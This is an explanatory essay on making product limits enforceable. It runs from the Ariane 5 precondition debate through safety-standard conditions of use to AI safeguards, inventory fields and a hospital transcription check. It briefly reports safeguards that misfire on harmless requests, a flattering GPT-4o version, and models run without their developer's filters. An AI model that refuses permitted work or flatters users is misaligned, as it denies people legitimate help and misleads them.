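"Horizontal bias" is the number that became too large. Programmers call a limit like the one on its size a precondition, because it must be met before a piece of code runs. Jézéquel and Meyer thought that stating this precondition in the code could have helped in three ways. The check might have failed during testing and revealed the problem. It could also have stayed on during the flight, although they accepted that the computer probably had no capacity to spare. Most importantly, they thought, reviewers would have seen the condition beside the code and checked whether Ariane 5 met it. They concluded that this approach would probably have prevented the crash. They had an interest in that conclusion, since their example used Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed and his company sold.

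Garlington (1997), a flight-control engineer at Lockheed Martin, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, pointing out that the example condition was wrong. It checked a whole number, but the failure happened while a decimal number was being converted into a whole one, so the software would have failed before reaching the check. The condition also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted a negative number too large for the format. These mistakes are easy to correct in a short article, but two experts made them even though they knew what had gone wrong, so an engineer who considers the failure unlikely could do worse.

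In a draft, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997), Garlington listed five things that had to happen for reviewers to catch the problem. Someone had to write the condition correctly. The reviewers needed the right expertise and Ariane 5's flight path, which the specification left out. They also had to read the code rather than other documents, and notice this condition among all the others. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance, all of them would happen about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A condition in the code can therefore get lost much as a warning in a report can.

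If the check stays on during the flight, someone must also decide what the software should do when the check fails. Ariane 5's guidance unit detected the error and shut down, as programmed. Another check that triggered a shutdown would also have destroyed the rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead.

Garlington preferred testing the real guidance unit in a simulation of the whole flight. This would very probably have revealed the fault, which appeared on a normal flight path and had an obvious effect. Jézéquel later replied that the article was less ambitious than Garlington had assumed.

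In 1998 the computer scientist Peter Ladkin partly agreed with each side. Like Garlington, he thought the main mistake was in the requirements for Ariane 5, and that a different programming language would not have corrected it. But he also thought programmers should have to state such limits explicitly and mark any place where they had chosen not to handle an error. Safety reviewers would then have something specific to examine, though they could still overlook it.

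Gillon (2000) noted in an online discussion of the accident that the Ariane 5 team had also reused a complete guidance unit, not just its code. People who buy a finished unit may never look at the code inside, so they need to be told its limits in a way that requires a response.

### Conditions that the buyer has to answer

Companies that make safety equipment often pass on their products' limits to users as conditions of use. The product's safety claims hold within these limits, and users must stay within them.

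A chip company may design a part before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The company has to guess what the rest of the car will do and write down its guesses. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) calls these "assumptions of use" and gives timing limits as one example. A company designing a braking chip might assume that another part of the car checks the chip every ten milliseconds.

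Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the company that puts the chip into a car must then show that each assumption is true there. If one is false, engineers assess the effect. They can accept a harmless difference; otherwise, they must change the car's design or the chip, as the engineering firm Embitel explains.

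IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety electronics, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual with components they claim meet the standard. Car suppliers also use safety manuals. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines safe software as software that meets its safety requirements "under the conditions stated in the safety manual". A buyer who ignores the manual therefore can't rely on the safety claim.

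Under the European standard *EN 50129* (CENELEC, latest edition 2026), a supplier of railway signalling equipment lists "safety-related application conditions" in its safety case, the documented argument that the equipment is safe. For example, the supplier might require a railway to test a track sensor every year.

| System | Who states the condition | Who must confirm it | What happens if it cannot be met |
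|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of use (ISO 26262) | The supplier of the part | The company putting the part into a vehicle | Engineers assess the difference, then accept it or change the vehicle or the part |
| Safety manual (IEC 61508) | The supplier of the component | The company building the larger system | The builder has to change the design or find other evidence of safety |
| Application conditions (EN 50129) | The supplier, in its safety case | The company building the larger system, or the railway if the builder passes the condition on | Someone has to justify another safeguard, or the safety case has a gap |

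In railways, an independent assessor also examines the safety case. BSI's *EN 50129* doesn't set the approval process for safety authorities, so the consequences of a gap depend partly on national rules.

Readers of AI documentation rarely have to give this kind of answer. A developer may advise against using a speech model in high-risk settings, but a hospital can install it without replying. Under a system like the railway's, the hospital would have to explain in writing how it meets the condition, and someone else would check the explanation.

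Conditions of use can still get lost. Šljivo and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 specifies what information companies need but gives no guidance on capturing and checking assumptions systematically. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes difficulties in dividing the safety work between a car maker, its main supplier and a chip company. In railways, long lists of conditions are hard to manage, and an ambiguous condition may mean that nobody takes the intended precaution.

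These engineers' accounts don't include counts of missed conditions, but arithmetic supports the concern about long lists. If a system has 20 components with 30 conditions each, a builder who checks all 600 and gets 99% right will still make six mistakes on average.

### What happens if the customer reads nothing?

AI developers can build some limits into their products too. A useful way to compare the methods is to ask what each one does when nobody reads the documentation:

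| Method | Effect if the customer reads nothing |
|---|---|
| Text field in a software inventory | None |
| Contract term | None until somebody discovers a breach |
| Safe default | The safe setting applies until somebody changes it |
| Blocked use | The software refuses requests that it recognises as prohibited |
| Separate access | Customers without approval cannot use the riskier version |
| Required confirmation | Work stops until somebody confirms, perhaps without checking |

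A default protects people only if the supplier chooses it well. The default setting in Amazon's face-matching software, for example, was looser than the one Amazon recommended to police.

Separate access lets a developer give approved customers more freedom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, released in November, use the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

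Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards in the versions released in June. Fable could block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, send it to the model Opus 4.8 and tell the user about the switch. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. A typical customer with 10,000 sessions a month could therefore see up to 500 switches, and a biology laboratory would probably see switches in a higher share of its sessions.

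Forrester also points out that customers depend on these safeguards without operating them. A laboratory that builds its work around Fable should therefore retest its usual requests after each update.

Anthropic designed these restrictions to prevent misuse, so they would not stop a well-meaning nurse from trusting an invented dose. A developer could address that problem the same way, by offering dosing features only to hospitals that have shown how a pharmacist will check the answers. The developer would need to repeat the review occasionally, because hospitals could change their procedures.

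Contract terms are weaker because they leave the software unchanged. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but only after discovering the violation. Developers have much less control over people who download a model. The restrictions may also disappear from the licence when another developer publishes a modified version, as has happened with Google's Gemma models.

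### Fields that software can read

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a product. Companies use these inventories to find out, for example, which products contain a faulty library. Two common formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models.

SPDX has a "limitation" field and CycloneDX has a "technical limitations" list, both of which accept ordinary text. A developer can enter "may invent speech during pauses", and a hospital's software can copy the warning into a database intact. But the software will still install the model unless somebody has written a rule to stop it. An empty field is also ambiguous, since the developer may know of no limitations or may not have filled it in.

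SPDX also has a safety risk field with four fixed levels: low, medium, high and serious. A hospital could program its installation software to reject any model marked "serious", so the warning would take effect even if nobody opened the inventory. The rule would still be too crude for many warnings, because the same model might be safe for drafting letters but dangerous for reading prescriptions.

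*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a more detailed format for AI agents. In the main example, an agent decides whether vibration in a wind turbine's gearbox means a bearing is failing. The card says not to use this diagnosis if the bearing was greased within the previous 48 hours, because the vibration signal is then unreliable. The agent should refer the case to a person instead.

The example also shows that a limit can look fully enforceable when only part of it is. The card contains a formal rule that a computer can apply, based on the vibration, the amount of metal in the oil and the turbine's operating mode. The greasing condition appears only as an English phrase outside that rule. A program that applied only the rule could send out a repair crew the day after someone greased the bearing. To prevent this, the agent would also have to read the phrase correctly and have access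 to the maintenance records. Ferreira, who works at Mondegreen.ai, reports prototype cards in energy and pharmaceuticals, so there is little evidence yet about how agents use them in practice.

### A transcription limit as a default, a check and a confirmation

Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking product whose documentation contains this limit: "The speech model may add words nobody said. Compare drugs, doses and diagnoses with the recording." The supplier could build it into the product in three places:

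| Part | What the product does | If the requirement is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Keeps the audio until a doctor approves the note | The doctor cannot approve an AI note that has no recording |
| Check | Compares the drugs, doses and diagnoses with a transcript from a second speech model | The doctor has to play the audio wherever the two disagree |
| Confirmation by the hospital | Asks a named manager to confirm that the hospital may store audio, has tested the product on its own recordings and has given doctors time for checks | The product produces drafts but cannot add them to patient records |

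The two speech models should come from different developers and use different training data. If one was trained on the other's transcripts, both might add the same words that no one spoke.

How much work would the check create? At the rate measured for Whisper, 1.4% of ten-second clips, a doctor with 20 appointments of 15 minutes would have about 25 clips a day with invented words. Assume that the check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other clips:

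clips flagged = (25 × 0.90) + (1,775 × 0.02) ≈ 58

The doctor would spend about ten minutes a day listening to flagged clips, and between two and three inventions would still get through. If the check wrongly flagged 10% of clips instead of 2%, the doctor would need more than half an hour to play about 200 clips, and many doctors would probably stop listening carefully. These numbers are illustrative, so a hospital should measure both kinds of mistake on its own recordings before turning the check on.

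The supplier also has to answer Garlington's question about what happens when a check fails. Keeping the draft and asking the doctor to listen to ten seconds of audio is safer than deleting every disputed phrase or shutting down the product. Deletion could remove a real allergy that the second model missed, and a shutdown could leave a busy clinic without notes.

The manager could easily start giving the confirmation without thinking. The product can make this less likely by prompting for the test results and automatically checking that audio storage is on. It should also require a new confirmation whenever the supplier changes the speech model, since the old test may no longer apply.

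### Limits that nobody can build in

Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the limit applies. Ariane 5's computer could check a numeric limit by comparing two numbers. A note-taking product can detect a missing recording, but it can't detect whether a doctor listened to a clip or let it play while answering the phone. A chatbot with a high error rate for children under two can't apply a special rule for them if the user never mentions the patient's age.

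People can also remove a built-in limit. Anyone who downloads a model can usually run it without the developer's filters, and a hospital's programmers might turn off a check that slows down a clinic. The programmers may not know why the check exists, so a built-in limit still needs a written explanation.

Failures are hardest to prevent when nobody can describe them precisely. For example, some testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but to turn that feeling into a check, they would first have had to work out which answers were wrong and why.

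One partial solution is to restrict a product to tested conditions. If the Ariane programme had approved the guidance unit only for Ariane 4's flight path, Ariane 5 would have required new tests even though nobody foresaw the error. A hospital could limit a note-taking product to adult appointments in English until it has tested others. This is much harder for a general chatbot, because people can ask it almost anything and a small change in wording can produce a different failure. A developer that allowed only tested questions would have to block most of what its customers want to ask.
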